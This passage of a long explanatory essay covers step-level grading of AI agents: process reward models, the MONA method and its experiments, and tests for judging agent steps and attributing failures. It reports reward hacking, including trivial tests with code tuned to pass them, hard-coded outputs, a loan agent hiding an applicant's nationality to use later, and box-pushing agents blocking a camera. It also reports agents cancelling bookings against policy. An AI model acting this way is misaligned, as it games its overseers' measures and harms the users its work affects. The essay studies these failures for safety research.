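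Their method, PROGRS, subtracts the average score of the wrong answers to a problem from the score of each wrong answer. That average was 0.643 here, so the bonus for the 3/4 solution falls to 0.093. Right answers keep their full scores. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged and only reduces noise, which seems mistaken. A bonus of $b$ for every wrong answer adds $b \times P(\text{wrong})$ to the expected reward, which gives the model an incentive to be wrong more often. Removing that incentive is a better argument for the method than the one they give.

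A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PROGRS solved 74.9% of a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 69.7% for training on final answers alone with twice as many attempts per problem. The comparison tests the whole method, including its penalty for solutions whose step scores jump around.

The subtraction doesn't help much when every attempt at a problem fails. The final answers then don't distinguish between the attempts, so the PRM's ranking decides, and the 3/4 solution still gains from its 0.093. This is common. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that before training, a 7-billion-parameter model got no reward for any attempt on 41.7% of problems in MATH and 79.2% in a harder set. It also reports that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH problems but much less well on harder ones, so the PRM is least reliable on the problems where training depends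 on it most. When a model was trained directly on combined PRM scores, those scores rose while its correctness stayed flat.

Agrawal and colleagues use the process reward model only when all attempts at a problem fail, and only to compare steps from different attempts at that problem. A trick that raises every score by the same amount is therefore not rewarded, but one that appears in only some attempts still is, because it raises those attempts' scores above the others. Agrawal and colleagues report that average accuracy on six benchmarks improved by about 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a smaller one.

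DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the development of its reasoning model R1 but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project from DeepSeek's own report, gives DeepSeek's reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and judging whether an intermediate step is correct is also hard. A model-based process reward also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and retraining the PRM in response complicates the whole system. For R1-Zero, the version trained purely by reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used fixed rules that checked the answer and the format.

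DeepSeek ran into the problem with another kind of reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training with a helpfulness reward model led to answers that scored well but didn't match what people wanted, and that performance on complex reasoning could suffer. Still, "inevitably" looks too strong. The later experiments support DeepSeek's objection to using raw PRM scores as the target, but they also suggest that a PRM can help when it only ranks attempts and the final answer still determines the reward.

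A more reliable checker would prevent some of these failures. A model might get a PRM to accept an invalid step, but it can't do that with Lean's kernel. A model rewarded only for valid steps could still earn full reward for steps that are true but useless. To discourage that, the grade also has to cover progress, which requires predicting how useful a step will be.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

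When a grade depends on a forecast, a model can gain by making a step look more promising than it is. It can also gain by using one step to change what happens at the next. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, propose a training method that removes the incentive for this second strategy, which they call *multi-step reward hacking*. They define it as an undesired strategy that earns a high total reward and needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. *Single-step reward hacking* needs only one undesired action that the grader rewards.

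Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and everything that follows. With $r$ for the reward at each step, it looks for the step $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor and $T$ is the last step. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, maximises only

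$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i) + r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward, and $r^{A}$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the step leads to. Later rewards don't affect the credit for step $i$, but the agent can still learn long plans if the overseer approves of their early steps.

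Grading each step isn't enough to get this effect, because a developer can reward every step and still count later rewards toward earlier steps. VeriGate does this by crediting each step with the sum of its own PRM score and those of all later steps. An early step then earns extra credit if it makes it easier for later steps to score well, however it does so.

MONA isn't limited to weak plans in principle. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the value that some expert $\mu$ would achieve from the next point, $s'$. The agent then maximises

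$$r^{I}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^{\mu}(s')\right] = Q^{\mu}(s,a),$$

so it takes the best available step on the assumption that the expert finishes the task. That step is at least as good as the expert's own choice. Farquhar and colleagues show that an agent that does this at every step does at least as well as the expert overall, and that it is optimal if the expert is. Any shortfall from the best possible result therefore comes from the approval, and the earlier limit of $2dT$ applies to its errors.

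### Easy tests and poor code

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on a two-step programming task. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a problem, each with an input and the expected output. It then wrote a program to solve the problem. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code.

A second, fixed copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the tests. Each test got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these was true, and 0 otherwise. The instructions didn't mention coverage, meaning whether the tests together would catch a bad program. One problem was to determine whether a triangle is isosceles, given the lengths of its sides. Ten tests that all use triangles with two equal sides can get full marks, even though a program that always returns "True" would pass every one.

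The incentive is easy to calculate. In the experiment, the reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the code. Suppose the agent's program would pass 70% of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set, and the grader would give either set full marks.

| | Thorough tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reward for the code | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.8 | 1.1 |
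| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The team ran each method ten times with identical rewards, changing only whether the reward for the code affected the credit for the tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then poor code that passed them. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but it did worse on high-quality tests that it never saw in training. MONA-trained models also tried easy tests, but didn't keep using them.

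As the table shows, MONA gives easy and thorough tests the same credit, so it didn't teach the model that coverage matters, and the choice between them depends on the model's existing habits. A grader could also have judged coverage on inspection, by noticing that all ten answers were "True". The experiment represents cases where the grader has an unnoticed blind spot, and it shows that ordinary training can teach a model to exploit the blind spot and that MONA can avoid this.

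The set-up was artificial because the team's prompt told the agent that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an "incorrect solution". They did this because Gemini was already so good at these problems that training had little to improve. They believe the prompt affected exploration and learning in subtle ways. The grader had no such instruction and was therefore stronger than the agent, as one of the team points out in a discussion under a blog post also titled *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah. MONA is meant for agents that are stronger than their overseers.

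The agent could still cheat within a single step. It sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected output from a list. The penalty for long code cancelled any gain from this, but MONA itself did not prevent it.

In another experiment, on loan decisions, a model learned under ordinary training, but not under MONA, to hide an applicant's nationality in a summary so that it could use that information in the next step.

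### How much foresight does the grader need?

The third experiment used a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The game ends when a camera detects a box going in, so an agent that plays as intended scores only once. It can score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each move subtracts 0.01, so a second box increases the reward the agent is trained to maximize if it takes fewer than 100 extra moves and training counts rewards that far ahead.

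Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the value function of a policy that behaves as intended, then added random noise to represent a worse forecaster. They also varied the horizon, the number of steps ahead that training took into account. With accurate approval, the fully short-sighted agent did the task properly, and agents with a long horizon blocked the camera. As the noise increased, short-sighted agents failed more often and needed a longer horizon to do the task. Even with a lot of noise, agents trained with some intermediate horizon performed well without blocking the camera.

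That is encouraging about imperfect graders, but the researchers could see which horizons led to blocked cameras. A developer who can't recognise the reward hacking would have to choose a horizon without that information. A longer horizon can also bring less reward. In one small example in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total reward of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91.

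Nathan Heath, an independent researcher, has begun to test approval that a program learns from examples. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), Heath trained one classifier to predict whether a step belongs to intended behaviour and another to predict whether it belongs to reward hacking, then used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

| | Blocked the camera and hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
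|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, and only the last is new. Heath's agents avoided the hack mainly because they learned very little. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most of its attempts failed. An agent that can't push one box into the hole provides little evidence about whether learned approval prevents it from pushing in two. Heath draws a similar conclusion and treats the result as a pilot.

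### Should the grader see what happened?

MONA's overseer has to judge a step before its consequences are known, and a model can exploit that. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues found that a shopping chatbot learned to earn good ratings for bad purchases when it was trained on ratings given before customers saw the product. They therefore favour showing graders the consequences, real or simulated, before they rate.

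Farquhar and colleagues reply that grading on results solves one problem but brings back another. They class telling customers what they want to hear as single-step reward hacking, which they would tackle by giving overseers better tools and more help. Grading on results gives a model an incentive to influence those results, possibly over several steps in ways that nobody notices.

The paper supports this with an experiment on the loan task, which replaced the overseer's approval of the summary with a simulated continuation. A fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval. Training was still short-sighted, but the agent learned to describe the same finances more or less favourably depending on nationality, and the tone swayed the fixed model's decision. Nobody had trained the fixed model to cooperate; the agent learned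 to steer it because doing so raised the approval it received.

The approval in this experiment was $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$, the expected result if a fixed model $\mu$ finishes the task. The prover of Setlur and colleagues uses the same quantity, and so does every label that comes from sampled completions. MONA therefore rules out using such labels as approval. Steering the prover towards success is mostly harmless when success means a correct answer to a maths problem, but if the measure of success has a flaw, a step that leads the prover to exploit it earns a reward.

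The two results are compatible because the simulations differ. In *RLHS*, the simulated outcome revealed facts that the chatbot couldn't change, such as the television's resolution. In the loan task, the fixed model's only information was the agent's summary, so the agent could influence the outcome through its wording. Showing consequences to a grader therefore seems safest when they reveal facts the agent couldn't influence. If the grader can look up those facts in advance, both sides of the argument could accept her grade.

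In the discussion under the MONA blog post, one author recommends allowing some feedback from the world by letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. If the agent clicks "Menu" when it should have clicked "Book", an overseer who sees the next page will notice. This gives up a little protection to avoid many simple mistakes. Neither team has tested the other's method on its own task, so there is no direct comparison of the two methods.

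### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the airline agent that proposes to cancel a booking before looking for a new flight.

| Source of the approval | For the early cancellation | What training can reward |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | She asks whether she could get the customer onto a new flight from here | Only plans that she could carry out |
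| The overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | She asks whether cancelling now is likely to help the agent | Plans whose point she can see |
| The overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market | Traders bet on the agent's final score | Plans that the predictor expects to score well, including reward hacks |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | She takes over after the cancellation, and her result becomes the grade | Hacks that the agent can nudge her into completing unawares |
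| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent rebooks in a copy of the airline's system | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | The agent rebooks for the real customer, and the final score becomes the grade | Anything that ordinary reinforcement learning rewards |

They expect the overseer to often be able to predict the step's usefulness without working out the whole plan herself, because judging a plan is easier than making one. They describe the approval in their main language-model experiments the same way, although the test grader checked only validity and correctness. The loan experiment with the fixed model shows the danger of having someone else finish the task.

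Traders in a prediction market bet without seeing the outcome, but in the loan task they might still notice the hidden nationality, realise that it will lead to a high score, and bet accordingly. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was promising, based on an accurate forecast of a flawed score. Better forecasting therefore makes approval more reliable only if traders are asked about what the overseer wants. More accurate forecasts of the measured reward bring MONA closer to ordinary reinforcement learning.

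Farquhar and colleagues do not determine where on this scale the best compromise lies. Heath's pilot is a first attempt to find it, in one small environment.

### What the agent never learns

An agent trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy if its overseer can't see that it is good. The 2025 MONA paper says that AlphaGo's Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. To an overseer without AlphaGo's foresight, Move 37 would look like pushing a box in front of the camera, since neither seems to help until later. MONA therefore reinforces neither, while ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces both. The paper advises against using MONA on the systems of the time, whose reward hacking developers could usually detect and correct. The method is intended for much more capable systems, and for special cases in which even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable.

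The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes had argued in 2023 that the loss would be far greater. His *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* discusses a proposal he learned from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. A MONA author has since confirmed that the proposal is the same idea as MONA. Under the proposal, an AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world, then proposes a step. People audit a small share of these proposals before anyone carries them out. Each audit affects only the thinking that led to that proposal.

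Byrnes agrees that training on step approval solves the narrow problem it addresses. Without it, an AI might take a small harmful action that happened to help, such as gaining influence it shouldn't have, and training would reinforce the action before anyone noticed. He accepts that the AI would still learn to propose steps that look better than they are, but thinks this is much less dangerous. He is more worried that the AI could develop long-term goals of its own. To predict an audit, the AI has to think about the future, because the auditor does, and this could lead it to form goals about the future. The MONA paper also says that its method offers no guarantee against an agent that pursues such goals without any incentive from training.

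His strongest objections concern what the AI could still accomplish. An AI designing an aeroplane might propose to email a bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. This may be the right question, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't tell. If approval is the only thing guiding the AI, she has to not only recognise that the question is reasonable but also pick it out from a thousand similar ones that wouldn't help the project. To do that, she might have to repeat much of the work herself.

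The AI may also propose a step to gather information, such as buying a $225 copy of a laser safety standard because it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The purchase is worthwhile only if the AI really is unsure. The physician in the X-ray example had the probabilities in front of her, but the auditor can't see whether the AI is unsure. Training on the auditor's approval therefore favours steps that look useful to her over steps that would resolve the AI's own uncertainty.

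Byrnes suspects that an AI trained in this way might be unable to do anything significant. He warns that his argument assumes an AI that learns mainly by reinforcement, much as he thinks a human brain does, and may not apply to language models, which start with a great deal of knowledge from human text. The author who replied under the blog post expects a milder effect on today's agents. An agent might click a wrong link now and then, but the overseer would see the history and approve going back. That is plausible for booking a table, where mistakes do little harm and an overseer can follow every step. MONA's experiments with language models don't show what would happen when designing an aeroplane, because each task had only two steps.

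## How to tell which kind of step a task contains

A developer grading an agent step by step needs to know which grades will still hold when the run is over. The type of task is a poor guide, because mathematics includes steps that nobody can judge on inspection, and many customer service steps are easy to judge that way. Six tests give better evidence. Two of them, writing down the grading rule and estimating what it would take to undo a step, take a few minutes. The other four need recorded or simulated runs.

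### Write the rule without the future

The developer writes a rule for approving the step. A colleague should be able to apply the rule even if the record stopped right after that step. She then deletes every phrase that refers to a later event, such as "leads to" or "turns out". If the remaining rule still covers the property she cares about, and someone has the means to check it, that property is locally verifiable.

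A grader can check that the airline customer said yes before the agent cancelled by reading only the steps up to the cancellation. Whether cancelling stranded the customer depends on what happened afterwards. DeepMind's rule for a major mistake in a word problem includes both kinds of criterion. A grader can judge on inspection whether a step "states something incorrect", but needs to consider what follows to judge whether it "would have to be undone".

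Some words require the labeller to make a forecast, even if this isn't obvious. A labeller who must approve "relevant" searches has to guess what each search will find. Rewording a rule so that it can be checked on inspection can also change what it tests. "The agent looked for a seat before cancelling" is easy to check, but where the airline reinstates bookings for free, this rule penalises agents that cancelled first and did no harm.

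Even a rule about the past can be hard to apply. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026), two people labeled 120 customer-service conversations from τ²-Bench and agreed on whether the agent had complied with the written policy in only 65% of them. They then met and settled on a narrower criterion, under which an agent complies if the final state does, even if it made and corrected missteps along the way. Agreement rose to 74%, though Cohen's kappa was still only 0.31. The new criterion would also fail this test, because it made the label depend on how the conversation ended.

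### Keep the step and change what follows

Another test is to cut the record after the step, attach several different continuations, and ask the grader the same question about the step each time. A simulator can generate the continuations, or a person can make them up. They should vary both what the agent does next and how the world responds. Suppose an early cancellation is followed by a free seat in nine of ten continuations and a full flight in the tenth. The verdict on "left the customer with a flight" changes with the continuation, so that criterion is consequence-dependent, while the verdict on "got an explicit yes" is the same in all ten.

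One real change of verdict settles the matter, but a series of identical verdicts doesn't. If a share $q$ of continuations would change the verdict, the chance that $n$ random ones include none of them is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

If each continuation independently has probability $q$ = 0.1 of revealing a problem, there is a 35% chance that none of ten continuations will reveal it, and it takes 29 continuations to bring that chance below 5%. If the problem appears only when flights fill up, a simulator in which they never do will not reveal it, however often the developer runs it.

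The test can also show a dependence that isn't there, if the grader has outcome bias or if a continuation reveals a fact that was already fixed at the time of the step, such as the resolution of a television. It helps to give the grader all relevant facts of this kind beforehand. It also helps to have her grade some continuations twice, which shows how often her verdict changes when the continuation hasn't.

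### Grade before and after

Comparing a prefix judgement with a hindsight judgement takes less work, because it needs only the continuation that actually happened. The rank shifts in JEV's scores for household tasks came from such a comparison. A large shift means the judge couldn't assess the step in advance, though a better judge might have.

Some consequences are immediate enough to predict from the prefix. In *Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (Yang, Gao et al., 2026), a model saw a phone's screen before each action and predicted the action's effect. The model then judged whether the agent had completed its task, using only those predictions and the final screen. Its judgment matched the benchmark's verdict on 93.0% of runs. A judge that relied on the final state matched 91.2%, so the final screen may have supplied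 most of the evidence. Still, the screen before a tap on a clearly labelled button usually shows what the tap will do.

A small shift can also mislead, because the judge may be equally wrong both times. The hindsight grade isn't always the more useful one, either. In *DENSE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted command-line tasks, another model graded their actions, and the agents started again with the grades as advice.

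| Agent | Passed after prefix grades | Passed after whole-run grades |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.4% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 46.8% | 47.9% |

Neither view was consistently better. The comparison isn't clean, because the grader considered one action at a time in the first case and the whole run in a single call in the second. If the grader paid less attention to each action in the single call, hindsight may have helped more than the table shows.

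### Compare validity with success rates

A developer can check whether valid steps are also useful in a given task by first having people label a sample of steps as valid or invalid. She then has a model finish the task several times from just before each step and several times from just after it. The success rate from after the step minus the rate from before it estimates the step's advantage.

If the success rate stays about the same after valid steps and drops after invalid ones, grading steps for validity is enough, as it nearly was in GSM8K. A valid step followed by a sharp drop is a dead end, like opening with 4 − 3 = 1 in the Game of 24. An invalid step with no drop is a mistake that the model can correct or that the check on the final answer doesn't catch.

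As with step labels from sampled completions, these rates measure the solver's ability as well as the step. They are also noisy. Suppose the model succeeds in 8 of 16 attempts from before a step and in 4 of 16 from after it. The drop is 0.25, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{16} + \frac{0.25 \times 0.75}{16}} \approx 0.17,$$

so it could easily be chance. With 64 attempts on each side and the same rates, the standard error would be about 0.08, and the drop would be hard to dismiss.

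### Price a reversal

A developer can gauge how much a wrong grade on a step matters by asking how hard the step would be to undo and how long a mistake would go unnoticed. This is the $u$ in the limit on a grader's losses. The answers don't indicate whether the step's quality depends on later events.

Suppose an agent deletes a folder of old logs. If there is a 1% chance that someone will need them, and rebuilding them would take 200 hours, the expected loss is two hours. A five-minute backup is worth making, and once it exists, a grader can approve the deletion without predicting whether an auditor will want the logs.

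Undoing a step can do more damage the longer one waits. Reversing a change to a shop's database loses nothing in the first minute, but a day later it may wipe out a day's orders. Some effects can't be reversed. For example, deleting a sent email doesn't make the recipient forget it.

A repeated mistake can also be hard to notice when each instance is easy to undo. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), a paper on training web agents, defines a failed run's *first fatal step* as the earliest step after which the agent can no longer finish within its step budget. Every failed run has exactly one, provided that the task was solvable at the start and the website always responds in the same way to the same action. Suppose an agent has a budget of 30 steps and is four steps from finishing, but at step 10 it starts clicking back and forth between two pages. The first fatal step is step 27,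 because only three steps remain after it. Each earlier click was easy to undo, but the time to intervene was step 10, when the loop began. The paper distinguishes this strict definition from a second reading, in which the fatal step is the start of a loop that the agent never escapes.

### See how early the outcome shows

The last of the six tests is to cut many runs short at different points and check how well someone can predict their results. If the predictions are accurate after a few steps, those steps already contain much of what a grader needs, but if they are accurate only near the end, a grader who approves early steps is doing little better than guessing.

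In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) tried this on τ²-Bench, on BFCLv3, which covers calls to software tools, and on AgentClinic, in which an agent investigates a patient's illness and gives a diagnosis. They had three models attempt each task 50 times and kept only tasks on which a model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They then trained a small model, Precog-RM, to place runs of the same task close together if they ended in the same way. For a new task, Precog-RM needs a few finished runs with known results. It classifies an unfinished run by whether that run lies closer to the successes or the failures.

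Precog-RM made a prediction only when its confidence reached a threshold, and otherwise let the run continue. At a threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of the τ²-Bench runs early, and its predictions were correct for 84% of those. On BFCLv3, it stopped 37% early and was correct for 90%. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 led to more early stops but reduced accuracy to 74% on τ²-Bench and 77% on BFCLv3.

On AgentClinic, early prediction stayed near chance at every threshold, but given complete runs, Precog-RM distinguished successes from failures reasonably well, with an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.87 depending on the agent. The evidence seems to appear late in the run, which is plausible for a diagnosis that may depend on one test result.

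A stronger predictor might still find useful signs in the early steps. AgentClinic also had the fewest test tasks, only 13 or 14 per model, so the result applies to this predictor on these cases and doesn't establish what a doctor could foresee. On the other two benchmarks, the predictor's success in forecasting failure doesn't show which step caused it, and the predictor may be picking up habits of the agent that accompany failure without causing it. A grader who penalised every step in a failed run would penalise many sensible ones.

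### When all the graders agree

Agreement among graders doesn't show that a step can be judged on inspection, though developers often treat it as a sign that it can. Graders who look equally far ahead make the same mistakes. If ten people stop thinking about a chess move once they see that it gives check, they will all agree that it is good, even if it lets the opponent take the queen. The professional commentators who took AlphaGo's Move 37 for a mistake also agreed with each other.

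In Im's study, a model judged each of 2,160 conversations twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with τ²-Bench's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, in only 56.2% of cases. The judge passed 92.3% of the conversations that the benchmark marked as failures. It had read the transcripts but had no record of the correct final database, and judging a conversation again couldn't provide one.

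High agreement therefore shows that graders apply the same standard to the same information. To find out whether that information is enough to judge a step, at least one grader needs more of it than the others, for example by checking what happened after a random sample of approved steps.

### Repair one step and try again

Once a run has failed, the most direct test is to change one step and see whether the run would then have succeeded. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the *decisive error* in this way. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with step $t$ corrected. In a failed run, the decisive error is at

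$$t^* = \min\{t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\},$$

the earliest step whose correction turns failure into success. If the airline agent had searched instead of cancelling, its customer would still have had the old flight, so the cancellation is the decisive error.

Whether a mistake counts as decisive depends on how the run continues after the correction. The formal definition assumes that the later actions become correct too. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any solvable run decisive, even a harmless one, because a perfect continuation would succeed from there. If the original agent continues instead, it may make another mistake two steps later.

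The team's dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures by groups of cooperating agents. Three experts spent 84 hours finding the steps that contained the decisive errors, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. GPT-4o then tried to find the same steps using three methods. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over the conditions with and without access to the correct final answer.

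| Method | Automatically designed groups | Hand-built group |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Read the whole log at once | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Read step by step and stop at the first mistake | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Keep choosing the half that contains the mistake | 20.3% | 6.9% |

The best method for finding the exact step, reading step by step, averaged only 14.2% over the two columns. Reading the whole log was the best way to find which agent was responsible, but it did worse than guessing at finding the exact step in the automatically designed groups. On the hand-built group's longer logs, though, it came within five steps of the right one 43% of the time.

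Newer models do better with some of the same simple methods. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on the same failures. When the models repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake, they found the exact step in 31.5% to 37.5% of cases, compared with about 16% for GPT-4o across both kinds of group. Reading step by step found 22% to 27%, and reading the whole log at once still found only 15% to 18%. *DeFA*'s own method maps which later steps used which earlier results, then traces the failure back through the map. In one log, an agent retrieved a film ranking, a second agent left *Demon Slayer* out of a comparison, and a later step reported five shared films instead of six. The map connects the wrong total to the comparison, and checking the comparison against the ranking shows that the second agent made the mistake. With this method, the same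 three models found 48.9% to 52.7% of the decisive errors.

Some methods score much higher, but mostly on errors that researchers planted. Who&When Pro takes successful runs and injects one error into each, and DeFA located up to 80.3% of those errors in a sample of 300. Reading the whole log was enough to find about 70%, so planted errors are easier to spot. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier that found 90.9% of the planted errors in the full set, but only 27.1% of the decisive steps in a collection of natural failures.

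The labels also have problems. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that someone who reads a finished transcript can't tell what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. Many failures also have no decisive error. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed 596 failed customer-service runs and found that only 66 contained a step that put the goal out of reach. In most of the others the agent gave up, and the convention is to label the step where it gave up, which is near the end. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading anything, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time in their tests.

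A better procedure is to carry out the repair. In *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), an agent works in the simulated back office of an online shop. After a failure, another model chooses one step and proposes a replacement action. The simulator returns to the state before that step, makes the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the agent's original action five times from the same point, as a placebo. With $\pi$ for the agent, $a$ for its action and $a'$ for the replacement, the difference in success rates estimates

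$$Q^{\pi}(s,a') - Q^{\pi}(s,a),$$

so the score measures how much better the replacement is for this agent.

The placebo matters because agents sometimes recover without help. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) reports that another method, DoVer, accepts a repair that succeeds in two of three replays. If an agent would recover by itself 30% of the time, a useless repair would pass that test in about 22% of cases.

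The best of 13 models raised the agent's success rate by 51 points over the placebo, on 62 failures that the agent almost never recovered from unaided. Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs live and approve or replace each irreversible action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best at repairing failures afterwards, was the worst of five at preventing them, and scored 14.5 points lower live than in hindsight on the same runs. The live task was harder, since the supervisor didn't know whether the run would fail and lost five points for every intervention, but anyone who has to approve a step in advance is in the same position.

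### Six steps compared

The next table applies the six tests to six steps. The tests concern whether the line of algebra is valid and whether each of the other steps was a good choice. A database migration moves data into a new structure, and a refactor rewrites code without changing what it does. The entries are estimates.

| Step | Rule without later events | New continuation | Hindsight | Valid but unsuccessful? | Undoing it | When the outcome shows |
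|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line of algebra | Follows from earlier lines | Same verdict | Same verdict | Rare in school problems | Rewrite the line | At once |
| Choice of proof strategy | Covers only whether the method applies | Verdict can change | Often changes it | Common | Hours of lost work | When the hard case works or stalls |
| Database migration | Backup works and a trial on a copy passed | Changes if odd records turn up | Changes it if data went missing | Possible | Cheap until new data arrive | Minutes for a crash, weeks for lost records |
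| Clarifying question | The request has two meanings | Changes with the reply | Changes it after one turn | Yes, if the agent can't use the reply | A little of the user's patience | After the reply |
| Literature search | Query and database match the agreed plan | Changes with the results | Changes it for papers found, seldom for papers missed | Common | Run another search | Soon for papers found, perhaps never for papers missed |
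| Code refactor | Existing tests pass | Changes with the next features | Changes it months later | Possible | Cheap until others build on it | Minutes for bugs, months for upkeep |

Only the algebra passes every test. Most of the other steps have a part a grader can check now and a part she has to predict. The literature search is hard to judge even after the review is finished. If the search misses an important paper, the agent may never find out that the paper exists, and the review will look complete. One remedy is to list ten papers any good search must find, before the agent starts, and then check how many it finds.

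### Make the step easier to judge

That check works because the grader sees the query together with its results. When a step is hard to judge, a developer can often enlarge it to include its consequence. For example, a refactor plus a test run is easier to grade than a refactor alone. But enlarging a step to cover the whole task turns step-level supervision back into outcome supervision. Inside a large step, the agent also regains the incentive that MONA removes, which is to use one action to set up a flattering result for the next. Nor does enlarging the step prevent the damage from a cancelled booking, because that damage happens within the step, before the grader sees it.

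Grading validity and strategy separately can reveal differences that a single score would hide. Im's annotators labeled each conversation separately for whether the agent handled the request correctly, whether it followed the policy, and whether it was right to change the database or leave it alone. The benchmark's own scoring matched the first label in an estimated 82% of cases but the second in only 65%. With separate grades, a developer can also weight each one by how much she trusts it, treating a broken rule as disqualifying and a doubtful strategy as a mild penalty.

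If a step is easy to undo, a reviewer can delay grading it. She might approve a refactor provisionally and grade it after the next three changes to the same code, once it is clear whether those changes went faster. This slows training, and it works only if the agent can't influence the evidence, for example by making the next three changes itself and choosing easy ones.

### Check before the database changes

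A step that is hard to undo has to be checked before the agent takes it. Im's study shows how simple such a check can be and how it can fail. Two models, GPT-4.1 and a smaller version, handled 90 airline and retail tasks under several conditions. Without safeguards, they changed the database when they should have left it alone in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. In a typical case, the agent cancelled a reservation against policy, and the conversation ended politely.

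Im compared model judges with a rule based only on whether the task called for any change to the database and whether one occurred. Of the 120 human-labelled conversations, 11 contained a forbidden change.

| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Fully correct conversations failed, of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy document | 0 | 40 |
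| Two-fact rule | 0 | 2 |

The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but Im counted a case among the 11 only if the agent had made a change that the task didn't call for, which is exactly what the rule detects. People found 53 wrong decisions about whether and how to change the database, and the rule caught 24 of them, which is a fairer measure of its performance. In most of the cases it missed, the task did call for a change, and the agent made the wrong one or made it at the wrong time. The rule also needs someone to specify in advance which requests call for a change, but it is still a useful first check for a method that makes no model calls.

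The rule scored finished conversations. Im also tested safeguards in which a model checked each proposed change before it reached the database, but these did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one retail conversation, the checking model rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it couldn't confirm that the order was still pending, and the safeguard then blocked the change. The agent had already retrieved the order's status, but the checker received only the first 800 characters of each message, and the status began at character 950. A grader needs the whole prefix to judge a step on inspection.

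### Demand a certificate of progress

Sometimes a developer can require each step to come with proof that it brings the end closer. Euclid's algorithm, a 2,300-year-old method for finding the greatest number that divides two others, does this automatically. Each line divides the larger number by the smaller one, then repeats the division with the smaller number and the remainder. For 252 and 198:

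$$\begin{aligned}
252 &= 1 \times 198 + 54\\
198 &= 3 \times 54 + 36\\
54 &= 1 \times 36 + 18\\
36 &= 2 \times 18 + 0
\end{aligned}$$

The last remainder before zero is 18, which is the answer.

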